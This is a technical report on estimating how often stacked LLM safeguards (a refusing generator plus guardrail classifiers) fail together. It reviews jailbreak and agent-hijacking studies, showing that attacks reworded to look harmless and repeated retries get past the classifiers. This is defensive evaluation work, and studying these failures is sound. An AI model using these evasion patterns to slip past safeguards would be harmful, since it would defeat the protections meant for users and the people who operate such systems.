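|---|---|---|---|
| Generator answers | 45 (9%) | 5 (1%) | 50 (5%) |
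| Classifier misses | 5 (1%) | 95 (19%) | 100 (10%) |
| Most that can get past both | 5 | 5 | 10 (1%) |

The overall rates are still 5% and 10%, but the limit on the joint failure rate drops from 5% to 1%. At most five fraud requests get past both, because the classifier misses only five, and at most five weapons requests do, because the generator answers only five. This is the upper Fréchet bound, applied to each stratum separately. If w is a stratum's share of all requests, a is the generator's rate in it and b is the classifier's, then

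joint failure rate ≤ Σ w · min(a, b).

This limit is never higher than the one from the overall rates, and it is lower only if the generator has the lower rate in some strata and the classifier has the lower rate in others. In the example with 90% easy and 10% hard requests, the generator has the lower rate on both kinds, so the limit is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 41% = 5%, the same as the limit from the overall rates.

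Using Karne's three levels of wording as strata hardly lowers the limit. At every level, Gemma answered a smaller share of requests than Llama Guard 3 missed, so the limit for that pair doesn't change. Qwen3Guard missed about 1% of blunt requests, while Gemma answered 1.9%. In a test with equal numbers of all three wordings, that difference would lower the limit only from 21.8% to about 21.5%. Strata are more useful if the suppliers have concentrated on different kinds of harm.

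In *Estimating bounds on the reliability of diverse systems*, Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2003) studied such limits for pairs of programs, including pairs assembled from existing products. They found that the limits depend heavily on how the programs' failure rates vary between classes of input and on how detailed the data are. In some cases the upper limit comes very close to the true rate before the system goes into operation.

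It is tempting to go further and multiply the two rates within each stratum. In their 2001 review, Littlewood and colleagues show what this leaves out. They write the joint failure rate as

joint failure rate = p1·p2 + cov1 + cov2,

where cov1 is the covariance of the two components' stratum rates, and cov2 is the average covariance of their failures within a stratum. The stratum rates determine cov1, which is 1.8 percentage points in the 90/10 example. Multiplying within strata sets cov2 to zero and gives 2.3%. The stratum rates alone would also allow a cov2 of 2.7 points, which brings the total to 5%.

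Littlewood and colleagues expect cov2 to be positive in most cases, because the inputs in one class tend to cause similar problems for both developers. They suggest that a regulator could reject any claim of a joint rate lower than the sum of the products. An integrator can't use that sum as a guarantee, because the true rate will usually be higher.

### Unknown mixes and small strata

The formula requires each stratum's share of actual use, which the integrator may not know. The joint rate is a weighted average of the strata's joint rates, so it can't exceed the highest of them. Without the shares, its upper bound is the largest min(a, b) of any stratum.

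For the fraud and weapons requests, the limit is 1% whatever the mix of requests. In the 90/10 example it is 41%, because users might send only hard requests. For Gemma and Llama Guard 3 it is 52.6%, the share of indirect requests that Gemma answered. The limit also assumes that every harmful request belongs to one of the tested strata and that the requests within a stratum resemble those in the test.

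Smaller strata mean fewer tests per rate. The fraud and weapons example has four measured rates, so each upper limit needs 98.75% confidence for all four to hold together with 95% confidence. For 5 failures in 500 tests, that limit is about 2.5%, so the integrator can guarantee a joint rate of at most 2.5%, not 1%. That is still much better than the 6.5% it could guarantee without strata.

Too many strata would reverse the gain. If the integrator split the same 1,000 requests into 20 strata of 50, there would be 40 rates to estimate. Even a component that never failed would then have an upper limit of about 12.5% on its failure rate in every stratum. The suppliers should therefore agree on a few broad strata before testing, and both must define them the same way.

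### When only one supplier reports strata

Often only one supplier will give a breakdown of its error rate. *The impact of 'difficulty' variation on the probability of coincident failure* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2004) describes a similar problem with the protection system of a nuclear reactor. The system had two channels, either of which could meet a demand to act. One channel consisted only of hardware, and engineers had estimated its failure rate for each type of demand, of which there were fewer than 20. The other contained software, and they had only an overall failure rate for it.

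Bishop and colleagues looked for the worst way the software failures could be spread over the types of demand. They assigned as many failures as possible to the type on which the hardware channel failed most often, then as many of the rest as possible to the next worst type, and so on. They called this "bin-filling".

Suppose that in the 90/10 example the generator's supplier reports rates of 1% on easy requests and 41% on hard ones, while the classifier's supplier reports only the overall 10%. The classifier misses 100 requests and there are 100 hard ones, so in the worst case it misses exactly the hard ones. The generator answers 41 of them, so the limit is 4.1%.

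However, the method assumes that failures are independent within each type of demand, and Bishop and colleagues warn that its worst case is too optimistic if they aren't. The assumption was plausible for their hardware, because all demands of one type relied on exactly the same equipment, but two requests about fraud can differ far more than two such demands.

Without the assumption, the limit in the example goes back to 5%, because the 50 requests that the generator answers (9 easy and 41 hard) could all be among the 100 that the classifier misses. Whatever the numbers, if only one supplier reports strata and nobody assumes independence within them, the strata never lower the limit.

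### A cap on the correlation

If the integrator has good reason to believe that φ is no higher than some value, it can put that value into the formula for the joint failure rate. With φ ≤ 0.2 in the running example,

joint failure rate ≤ 0.005 + 0.2 × 0.065 ≈ 1.8%.

*Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic* (Miralles-Dolz, Gray and colleagues, 2022) extends this to cases where the two rates are also uncertain. The joint probability never falls when either rate or the correlation rises, so calculating it at the ends of the intervals gives its bounds. In one example, the first event has a probability of 0.2 to 0.3, the second has a probability of 0.45 to 0.5, and the correlation is between −0.2 and 0.4. The probability of both events is then between about 0.05 and 0.24. With no information about the correlation, it would be between 0 and 0.3.

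If the assumed correlation φ is higher than the two rates allow, the method returns the upper Fréchet bound. A cap on φ therefore helps only if it is below the maximum possible correlation, which is about 0.69 in the running example. With upper confidence limits of 6.5% for the generator and 12% for the classifier, a cap of 0.2 gives a joint rate of at most 2.4%.

Miralles-Dolz and colleagues also point out a second kind of dependence, between the errors in the two estimates. If both suppliers test on the same unusually easy sample, both estimated rates will be too low. An analyst who describes the uncertain rates with probability distributions must also make an assumption about this dependence, and it can matter as much as the choice of φ. The integrator avoids the problem by taking both upper limits at 97.5% confidence, a correction that works however the errors are related.

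The cap is hard to justify. *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Software-based Systems* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2002) reports that research has found no simple way to set an upper limit on the correlation between two channels. Measurements on language models don't suggest an obvious value either, since estimates of φ from Karne's figures and those of Mishra and colleagues range from 0.13 to 0.76.

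A cap on φ is mainly useful when one component has changed since both were tested on the same requests, because repeating that test would make the cap unnecessary. If the integrator measured a φ of 0.15 with the previous version of the generator, it might assume that φ stays below 0.2 with the new version. Yang's results give this some support, because the overlap between judges changed less from version to version than their error rates did. But those results cover only a handful of judges, none of which was a generator refusing requests.

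Borrowing a value of φ from other components is riskier. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' experiment with two agents, φ was 0.75 when the second agent ran a smaller model from the same company and 0.82 when it ran a Google model. The higher value doesn't establish that switching to another company made the failures more dependent, because the smaller model failed much more often than its partner, and unequal failure rates lower φ. The odds ratio doesn't have this problem. It is the number of joint failures times the number of joint successes, divided by the product of the two counts in which only one agent fails. On this measure, the two cases didn't differ significantly.

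### The beta factor

Reliability engineers have a similar problem with backup equipment. Two pumps may stop for unrelated reasons, but one flood or one maintenance mistake can also stop both, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The beta factor (β) is the share of a component's failures whose cause also disables its backup. For two identical components that each fail with probability p,

joint failure rate ≈ βp + (1 − β)²p².

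The first term covers common causes, and the second covers failures that coincide by chance. If p is 1% and β is 10%, both components fail about 0.11% of the time, or about 11 times as often as if they failed independently. *Fault Tolerant Systems* (61508 Association, 2023) gives formulas that also allow for common causes and apply to equipment with any number of redundant channels.

A generator and a classifier aren't identical, but we can define β as the share of the generator's failures whose cause also defeats the classifier. If β is 10%, 5 of the 50 answered requests in the running example get past both for a common reason, and about 4 of the other 45 do so by chance. The joint failure rate is then about 0.9%. To produce the example's 25 joint failures, β must be about 46%. On Karne's plainly worded requests, the same calculation gives a β between about 19% and 64% for Gemma, depending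 on the classifier. An integrator that assumed 10% would have underestimated the joint rate with all seven classifiers.

Hardware engineers can often list the causes that would make several components fail together, such as a shared power supply, and remove some of them by separating the equipment. They can also compare their estimate with records of past failures. Soft wording is one known cause of generators and classifiers failing together, but nobody has a complete list of such causes or a long record of failures.

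Even in established industries, the accepted limits on the chance of a second failure after a first may have little scientific basis. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini describe these limits as "rules of thumb" that an industry agrees are cautious enough. They add that there is comparatively little experience with software to support such agreement. Experience with guardrail classifiers is even more limited.

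An assessor who can't justify a firm cap might still be fairly confident that the failures coincide no more often than they would if they were independent. Littlewood and Povyakalo's *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system* starts from a subjective probability of this kind. Suppose the two error rates are known, and an assessor is 90% sure that the joint failure rate is no higher than the product estimate of 0.5%. If the assessor is wrong, the rate could be as high as 5%. The chance that the next harmful request gets past both is then at most 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5%, or 0.95%.

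That figure is a degree of belief, and the actual share of requests that get through may still be 5%. Being 90% sure is also hard to defend for a generator and a classifier, since most measurements so far show positive dependence between their failures.

### Joint rates for pairs in a longer stack

An integrator with three or more layers may know how often some pairs fail together. Suppose the integrator again adds the rule layer that misses 200 of the 1,000 requests. The generator and the classifier fail together on 25 requests, the generator and the rule layer on 10, and the classifier and the rule layer on 20. Let t be the number of requests on which all three fail. The known counts and t then determine the number of requests with each other outcome.

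| Layers that fail | Requests |
|---|---|
| All three | t |
| Generator and classifier only | 25 − t |
| Generator and rule layer only | 10 − t |
| Classifier and rule layer only | 20 − t |
| Generator only | 15 + t |
| Classifier only | 55 + t |
| Rule layer only | 170 + t |
| None | 705 − t |

No count can be negative, so t is between 0 and 10. The guaranteed limit for the whole stack is 1%, compared with 5% from the three separate rates.

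Some of this gain is possible without testing the generator. If one supplier sells both the classifier and the rule layer, it can count their 20 joint failures itself. The stack can't fail more often than that pair does, so this count alone lowers the limit to 2%.

In the example, the rule layer shares exactly as many failures with each of the other two layers as independence predicts. If it were also independent of their joint failures, all three layers would fail on 5 requests. But the classifier could also miss all 10 requests that get past the generator and the rule layer. Pairwise independence therefore doesn't justify multiplying the rule layer's failure rate by the joint failure rate of the other two.

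With more layers, a computer can find the limit by solving a linear program, which maximises a sum subject to linear conditions. For m layers there are 2^m combinations of success and failure, and each has an unknown share x of the requests. The program is:

- maximise the share on which all layers fail;
- keep every x at zero or above, and make them add up to 1;
- for each group of layers with a measured joint failure rate, make the shares of all outcomes in which the whole group fails add up to that rate.

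The result is the lowest limit that the measured rates can guarantee. Four layers have 16 combinations, but 50 layers have more than a quadrillion, so the method works only for short stacks.

Since the rates come from samples, Bhardwaj and colleagues replace each one with a confidence interval and optimise over all values inside the intervals. They call the result a moment-set certificate, where "moments" are the rates for single layers, pairs and larger groups. In the three-layer example, using six intervals that all hold with a joint confidence of 95% raises the limit from 1% to about 2.2%.

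Bhardwaj and colleagues tried the method on four agents running the same model on 717 tasks. They wanted a lower limit on how often all four succeed, which is the same problem with successes in place of failures. All four succeeded on 53.3% of the tasks.

| Information used | Range if the measured rates are exact | Lower limit with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Single agents and pairs | 50.8% to 55.7% | 24.6% |
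| Single agents, pairs and groups of three | 52.7% to 53.4% | 41.2% |

Adding the groups of three narrowed the range by about 86% and raised the guaranteed figure by more than 16 percentage points, with no new tasks. The guaranteed figure, 41.2%, is still 12 points below the observed rate, almost entirely because of the width of the confidence intervals. To check how much the result depends on the tasks being independent, Bhardwaj and colleagues recalculated it as if there had been only 478 tasks. The limit dropped by 2.7 points.

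Counting the tasks on which all four agents succeeded gives a much better result, with an ordinary 95% lower limit of about 50% from the same 717 tasks. The linear program is therefore most useful when nobody has tested the whole stack on the same requests, for instance because the data on each pair of layers come from a different study.

### Filling the gap with a fitted model

An analyst could assume a particular form of dependence and fit it to the pairwise failure rates, instead of allowing for every pattern of failures. Bhardwaj and colleagues show that this can underestimate how often all the components fail together. In their example, three components each fail 40% of the time, and any two of them fail together 26.5% of the time. A common statistical model, the one-factor Gaussian copula, attributes the overlap to a single hidden influence on all the components. Fitted to these rates,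 it implies that all three fail together about 20% of the time. But the same rates are equally consistent with the third component failing whenever the other two do, in which case all three fail together 26.5% of the time.

Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated this second system and used the fitted model to calculate a 95% lower limit on how often all three components succeed. The limit was correct in 36% of the simulations with 250 tests but only 1% of those with 2,000, because more data narrowed the interval around the wrong value. When they simulated a system that did fit the model, the limit was correct about 95% of the time. The linear program's limit was correct in every simulation of both systems.

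No test of single components and pairs can distinguish the two systems. An integrator with only such data can use a fitted model for a rough estimate, but not for a guarantee.

### A component that may never fail

In one case, multiplying two probabilities gives a valid limit without any assumption about how failures overlap. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes a system with two channels, either of which can bring it to a safe state. Channel A is an ordinary component with a known failure rate. Channel B is so simple, and its developers have analysed it so thoroughly, that it may be perfect, meaning it never fails on any input.

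Let pA be the chance that A fails on a random input, and let qB be the chance that B is imperfect. The argument has three steps:

1. The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. The chance of a system failure is therefore no higher than the chance that A fails and B is imperfect.
2. Whether B is imperfect is a fixed fact about B, which doesn't change from one input to the next. If pA is known, learning that B is imperfect doesn't change the chance that A fails on a random input.
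3. The chance that A fails and B is imperfect is therefore pA × qB, which is an upper limit on the system's failure rate.

The argument allows for the worst overlap by treating an imperfect B as if it failed every time A does. It therefore multiplies pA by the chance that B has any fault at all, not by the rate at which B fails.

A deterministic permission check in an AI agent could meet these conditions. Suppose an agent can send money, and a few lines of ordinary code block every payment to an account that isn't on an approved list. Developers can review such code line by line, and perhaps prove that it is correct. If they estimate a 2% chance that the code has any fault, and the generator complies with 5% of harmful payment requests, the chance that a harmful payment goes through is at most 0.1%.

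This 0.1% is an average over the cases the developers believe possible. No harmful payments go through if the check is perfect, but up to 5% of them might if it has a fault. The 2% is also a judgment, and it has to cover every way of bypassing the check, including an agent that can edit the list of approved accounts.

The argument doesn't work for a learned classifier. The classifier in the running example missed 100 requests in its test, so it is certainly imperfect and qB is 1. The limit is then 5% × 1, the same as the Fréchet bound. The classifier's 10% miss rate can't replace qB, because a miss rate measures how often a component fails, while qB is the probability that it has a fault. Even a classifier with no misses in 1,000 tests would be a poor candidate, since nobody can analyse a large neural network thoroughly enough to make perfection plausible. *Modeling the probability of failure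 on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues) likewise restricts the product to special cases in which the second channel is simple enough to be possibly perfect.

Being deterministic isn't enough either. Yang's deterministic rule layer still missed some harmful actions because it identifies harm by matching the text of a command against a short list of patterns, and no such list can cover every harmful command. A permission check is easier because it only has to compare an account number with a list.

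If the two probabilities are themselves uncertain, a subtler form of dependence returns. Suppose an assessor thinks it equally likely that one careful team or one careless team built both channels. With the careful team, pA and qB are both 1%. With the careless team, they are 9% and 19%. The averages are 5% and 10%, whose product is 0.5%, but the average of the two products is 0.86%. *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) therefore states the product rule only for the case in which both probabilities are known. An assessor who isn't sure of them can use values high enough to cover the careless team as well.

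A permission check protects only against the actions it controls. If 300 of the 1,000 harmful requests ask for dangerous information and 700 ask for a payment, the check does nothing about the 300. With a jailbreak rate of 5% for both kinds, up to 15 of the information requests and at most 0.7 of the payment requests would be expected to succeed. The limit for the whole set is then about 1.6%, nearly all of it from the information requests.

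## Do the rates and limits hold against an attacker who adapts or retries?

The Fréchet bounds still hold against an attacker who adapts, but the attacker can send requests to which the attested error rates don't apply. Suppose the attacker finds wordings that the generator in the running example answers 60% of the time and the classifier misses 70% of the time. For those wordings, the bounds put the joint failure rate between 30% and 60%, whereas the attested rates put it below 5%.

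Attackers can succeed far more often when they adapt to a specific model. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), a blog post by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes tests of agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page so that an AI agent will carry them out. Against an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers then developed new attacks for this model, and the best succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had not used during development. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated environments, so an attacker may not need to know much about the integrator's application.

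The overlap between failures can change too. Yang found that a rule layer and a language-model judge failed almost independently, but warns that this does not protect against an attacker who targets actions that both miss. An attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them.

### Three ways to count joint failures

Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three quantities that people often confuse when measuring safeguards under attack. A "behaviour" here is one harmful thing the attacker wants from the generator, in whatever wording.

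| Quantity | What the attacker does | What counts as a joint failure |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour overlap | attacks each safeguard separately, with its own prompts | both safeguards fail on the same behaviour, perhaps with different prompts |
| Prompt overlap | sends the same prompt to both safeguards | both fail on that prompt |
| Stack failure | attacks the whole application | a prompt gets a harmful answer out of the application |

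The joint failure rate in the running example is a prompt overlap, because both components receive the same 1,000 requests. It can differ greatly from the behaviour overlap. Suppose an attacker has, for every behaviour, one wording that gets past safeguard A but not B, and another that gets past B but not A. The behaviour overlap is then 100% and the prompt overlap is 0%. Stack failure could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, because each behaviour may or may not have a third wording that gets past both.

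An integrator therefore can't use a behaviour overlap in the formula for the joint failure rate. Even a correct prompt overlap doesn't show how often an attacker who targets the whole application would succeed.

### Seven safeguards under two attacks

Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023, and tried to get harmful answers for 100 behaviours. They chose a weakly protected model because φ is undefined for a safeguard that never fails. One attack was an automated search over wordings, and the other used a language model that rewrote its own prompts after reading the replies. Both took the safeguard into account.

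The table shows how often Vicuna gave a harmful answer with only the named safeguard in place, averaged over three runs.

| Safeguard | Plain requests | Automated search | Rewriting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 74% | 22% |
| System prompt that encourages refusal | 3% | 75% | 7% |
| Activation probe, early layer | 3% | 75% | 21% |
| Activation probe, middle layer | 3% | 73% | 21% |
| Token-anomaly check, which looks for odd text without using a model | 7% | 74% | 24% |
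| Likelihood filter, which blocks text that Vicuna finds improbable | 7% | 72% | 24% |
| Perturbation aggregator, which alters copies of the prompt and takes a vote | 3% | 65% | 19% |
| Guardrail classifier | 0% | 3% | 19% |

Every safeguard looks good on plain requests because Vicuna refuses most of them anyway. Against the automated search, only the classifier made a large difference. The searches behind the two 75% rates started from prompts that had already worked on the undefended model, so those rates don't mean that a safeguard helped the attacker.

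The classifier's failure rate was 3% under the search attack and 19% under the rewriting model. The rewriting model tried only about a thirtieth as many prompts as the search, which probably explains why it did worse against most of the safeguards, but not why it did better against the classifier. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that the classifier recognised the search's prompts as jailbreak attempts, while the rewriting model made the request itself look harmless. Softer wording had a similar effect on the classifiers in Karne's study.

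Without any safeguard, Vicuna gave harmful answers to the rewriting model 22% of the time, so the classifier stopped very little of that attack. A supplier who had tested only with the automated search could honestly attest a 3% rate, but an integrator who used that rate as an upper limit would be wrong by a factor of six.

The likelihood filter blocked all 100 prompts that ended in a known attack string, but none of the 100 fluent prompts from the automated search. If a supplier had tested the filter only on the attack string, its attested miss rate would be 0%, and so would the Fréchet upper bound, whatever the generator's error rate.

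### The comparison with no safeguard

In the running example, the generator's answer and the classifier's miss are recorded separately. Alotaibi and Ahmed instead recorded whether Vicuna gave a harmful answer with a particular safeguard in place. Because the same generator contributes to every record, even two useless safeguards would have strongly correlated failures.

To measure this effect, they ran the automated search three times on Vicuna with no safeguard. They compared which behaviours succeeded in each pair of runs and found a φ of 0.56 to 0.66, with a mean of 0.620. For the 15 pairs of safeguards that don't include the classifier, φ was between 0.49 and 0.65. Five pairs were above 0.620, but by at most 0.026, much less than the variation among the undefended runs. The study therefore found no evidence that the failures of any two of these safeguards are more correlated than the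 successes of two attacks on an unprotected model.

Most of this correlation comes from differences in difficulty, as in the earlier example of easy and hard requests. Vicuna is easily made to produce some behaviours and refuses others in almost any wording, so the records are correlated even if the safeguards have nothing in common.

When Alotaibi and Ahmed controlled for difficulty, measured by how often each behaviour succeeded without a safeguard, the average φ of the 15 pairs fell 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. They also fitted a statistical model in which the safeguards shared only difficulty. It predicted a φ of 0.487, or 83% of the observed value. These shares depend on the attack and the generator. Controlling for difficulty removed only 48% of the correlation under the rewriting model, and 34% when Llama-2-7B replaced Vicuna under the automated search.

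Pairs that include the classifier had a φ of only 0.01 to 0.11, but a φ this low doesn't necessarily mean the failures are close to independent. If one safeguard fails on 3% of behaviours and the other on 72%, φ can't be higher than about 0.11. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured about that value for the classifier and the likelihood filter, so nearly every behaviour that got past the classifier also got past the filter.

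Alotaibi and Ahmed measured prompt overlap by sending the same 800 attack prompts to every safeguard. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe had a φ of exactly 1 because neither blocked any prompts and both passed on whatever Vicuna answered, not because they share a weakness in detecting harm. Each also had a φ of 1 with the undefended model. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend including that model in every comparison of this kind, since the φ between two safeguards can't show that neither blocks anything.

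The results for Llama-2 show that a high block rate can be just as misleading. The middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, or 64%, but the φ between its record and the undefended model's was 0.965. Almost all the prompts it blocked would have failed against the undefended model anyway. An integrator would have learned this from the conditional miss rate, but not from the overall one.

### Attacking the assembled stack

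An integrator without access to the whole stack might estimate its failure rate by counting the behaviours on which every safeguard failed when attacked separately. For the six safeguards other than the classifier, this method predicted a failure rate of 47%. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the six together, the rate was 57%. The best of the six failed 65% of the time on its own, so adding the other five lowered the rate by about 7 percentage points.

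They also attacked four pairs of stacked safeguards. The predictions were 7 to 9 points too low, and no pair did better than its stronger member alone. With the classifier included, the full stack of seven failed on 2.3% of behaviours, compared with 1.7% predicted and 3.0% for the classifier alone. These differences are too small to interpret.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between prediction and result to interactions between the safeguards, but that can't be the whole explanation. The likelihood filter and the token-anomaly check almost never intervened against the search's prompts, so they had little chance to interact, yet the result for this pair was 72% when the prediction was 65%.

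Chance in the search could produce a gap as large as the one between 47% and 57%. Suppose two runs on the undefended model each succeed on 74% of behaviours, and their outcomes have a correlation (φ) of 0.62. Both runs then succeed on the same behaviour in only about 67% of cases. Requiring success in two separate runs therefore lowers the figure by 7 points even without safeguards, and requiring success in six lowers it further. The gap therefore doesn't measure how much the safeguards interfere with one another. An integrator still shouldn't rely on such a prediction, because it makes the stack look safer than it is.

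False refusals give clearer evidence that the safeguards interact. The full stack refused 83% of harmless requests, but the separate tests predicted only 60%, because the other 23% got an answer with each safeguard alone. On a second set of 400 harmless requests, the stack refused 99.5%, compared with a prediction of 90%.

The system prompt and the perturbation aggregator are the likely cause, because they change what the generator receives. The limits on false alarms assume that each layer behaves in the stack as it did in its own test, which wasn't true here.

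### How far these results apply

Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B are old and small, and the study tested only single messages, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current models. With 100 behaviours, the φ for a single pair in a single run is also uncertain, with a typical 95% confidence interval about 0.34 wide.

The method works worst with the most effective safeguards. The automated search succeeded on only about 15% of behaviours with undefended Llama-2, and the φ between two runs ranged from 0.17 to 0.50. After two runs, the results seemed to confirm those for Vicuna, but after the third they no longer did.

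Grading added some noise. The language model that graded the answers changed its verdict on whether an answer was harmful in 4.7% of repeated gradings. It also declined to grade 240 of 8,003 answers, most of which a second model judged harmful. One of the researchers labelled 618 answers by hand and found more harmful ones than the graders had. With these labels, the φ between undefended runs was 0.594 and no pair without the classifier exceeded it, so the main finding didn't change. The classifier's 3% under the automated search is far too low for grading errors to explain, but the small differences among the other safeguards are less certain.

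### When the attacker tries again

An attacker can also retry. Let q be the chance that one attempt gets past both components, and let k be the number of attempts. The chance of at least one success is then

between q and min(1, kq).

If each attempt succeeds with probability q, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is at least q, because the first attempt alone succeeds that often, and at most kq or 100%, whichever is smaller. With q = 0.5%, the product estimate in the running example, and k = 100, the range is 0.5% to 50%. If the attempts were independent, the chance would be 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%. With the actual joint failure rate of 2.5%, the range is 2.5% to 100%, and independence gives about 92%.

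The true figure depends on how much the chance of success varies between requests. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, calculate each request's chance of succeeding at least once and then average over all requests. If a request succeeds with probability r on each attempt, it succeeds at least once in k independent attempts with probability 1 − (1 − r)^k. In every row below, r averages 0.5% across requests.

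| Requests that can succeed | Chance per attempt | At least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% of requests | 100% | 0.5% |
| 5% of requests | 10% | 5% |
| 50% of requests | 1% | 32% |
| All requests | 0.5% | 39% |

If some requests always succeed and the others never do, retrying gains nothing and the lower end of the range is exact. Differences between requests can only reduce the figure below 39%. It would reach 50% only if no two attempts succeeded on the same request, for instance if the attacker had 100 wordings that each worked on a different 0.5% of requests.

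The results above apply to an attacker who wants one particular answer. An attacker who will accept any harmful answer can switch to a new request after each failure. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) treats the two cases separately. If every attempt uses a new random request, the chance of success is 39% in all four rows of the table, including the first, where retrying the same request gains nothing.

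*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) notes that many success rates already include retries, as Karne's did. Using such a rate as q would count the retries twice.

### What repeated attempts achieve in practice

Recent measurements of retries mostly concern prompt injection, the technique behind agent hijacking, rather than requests that a model should refuse. Anthropic published several of these measurements in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports others for an older model, taken from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. The independence column is calculated from the published rates.

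| Model and test | One attempt | Attempts | If independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, collected attacks | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, collected attacks | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 33% (13 of 40 scenarios) |
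| Claude Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7% (1 of 14 scenarios) |

Every measured rate is lower than it would be if attempts were independent, which is expected if some targets are harder than others. The last two rows have almost the same success rate per attempt but very different results after 200 attempts. In the computer-use test, all of the roughly 15 successes were in one scenario, and no attempt succeeded in the other 13. This pattern can't be inferred from the single-attempt rate alone.

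The attack success rate against Opus 4.5 stayed close to what independent attempts would predict for the first ten attempts, then fell far below that prediction. Schaeffer and colleagues explain this pattern with data on 159 harmful prompts. For each prompt, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially. But some prompts have such a small chance of success that they need very many attempts, and these prompts increasingly determine the average. The share of prompts that have not succeeded after k attempts then shrinks roughly as k^(−b), where b depends on the model. If b is 0.5, a hundred times as many attempts reduce that share only to a tenth. Llama 3 8B was an exception, because every prompt succeeded within the number of attempts allowed.

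Anthropic also tested Opus 5 in a browser with two safeguards, a probe that checks incoming content and a classifier that checks outgoing actions. It says that the two "fail independently" because they act at different points. Acting at different points doesn't guarantee independence, since an attack that disguises its purpose could get past both. No attack succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios, with ten attempts in each. This result doesn't depend on the safeguards being independent, because the test measured the whole system. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the newer model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test reported.

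### Limits that allow for retries

If the attacker resends exactly the same text, a classifier can give a better limit than kq. Suppose the input classifier in the running example always gives the same text the same score. Retries can then succeed only with the 10% of requests that it misses, so the joint failure rate stays at or below 10% after any number of attempts. The generator's answers vary, and it may eventually answer requests that it refused at first. Its 5% therefore no longer works as a limit, and the integrator must use the larger of its two attested rates.

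An attacker who rewords the request each time also gets a new classifier score, so the only remaining limit on the chance of success over k attempts is kq, where q is the chance that the model and the classifier both fail on one attempt. This limit multiplies any uncertainty in q by k. If 1,000 tests of the whole application produce no joint failure, the upper confidence limit is about 0.3% for one attempt but about 30% for 100 attempts. To lower the 100-attempt limit to 1%, the integrator would need about 30,000 tests without a joint failure.

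Limiting the number of attempts takes much less effort. If the application suspends an account after ten flagged or refused requests, an attacker with one account and a q of 0.3% has at most about a 3% chance of success, but with ten accounts the chance rises to up to about 30%.

The limit kq holds however the attempts depend on one another, as long as each attempt's chance of success is at most q. An attacker who learns from every refusal may have a much better chance on the hundredth attempt than on the first. The valid limit for 100 attempts is then the sum of their separate chances, and a test that sends each request once measures only the first.

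## How should the joint failure rate be measured and attested?

The bounds, strata and caps on correlation all compensate for not knowing the number of harmful requests on which both the generator and the classifier fail. An integrator with access to both components can get that count by testing them on the same requests. Karne says this kind of test takes few resources, just "a few thousand samples and a judge". An integrator without access depends on the suppliers, who could attest more than they do now.

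### A paired test, step by step

1. Fix the configuration: the exact version of each component, the system prompt, the sampling settings and the classifier's threshold. Decide how many attempts each request gets, what counts as a harmful answer and what joint failure rate would be acceptable.
2. Collect harmful requests that resemble what users send, and record a hash of the list, a short code that changes if anyone edits the list.
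3. Send every request to the generator with the classifier switched off. Keep the answers and log which model version produced each one.
4. Grade each answer as harmful or not.
5. Run the classifier on the same requests or, if it is an output classifier, on the answers from step 3. Keep its scores as well as its verdicts.
6. Count the requests in each cell of the two-by-two table. Report the joint failure rate and the conditional miss rate, each with its upper confidence limit.
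7. Switch the classifier on, and send the harmful requests and a set of harmless ones through the finished application.

In the running example, step 6 gives a joint failure rate of 25 in 1,000, or 2.5%, with an upper 95% limit of about 3.5%. The conditional miss rate is 25 in 50, or 50%, with an upper 95% limit of about 62%.

Making decisions before the test stops the integrator from adjusting it to suit the result. Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, published the list of test attacks and its hash before the first run, so any later edit would show up in the project's history. To choose an acceptable joint failure rate, the integrator can multiply each candidate rate by the expected number of harmful requests, as *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) does with failure rates per call. At a joint rate of 0.1%, an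 application that receives 10,000 harmful requests a month would give about ten harmful answers.

The log in step 3 matters because the name in a configuration file may not identify a version. Yang requested "deepseek-chat", but "deepseek-v4-flash" answered all 1,638 calls.

One answer per request gives an unbiased estimate of the single-attempt joint rate, but several answers are stronger evidence about any particular request. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compares single answers from Llama 3.1 8B with the majority result of 20 answers to the same prompt, produced with different random seeds and temperatures. A single answer matched that majority for 92.5% of prompts, and the majority of three answers matched it for 95%. Collecting several answers per request is therefore worthwhile if other people will reuse the results for individual requests.

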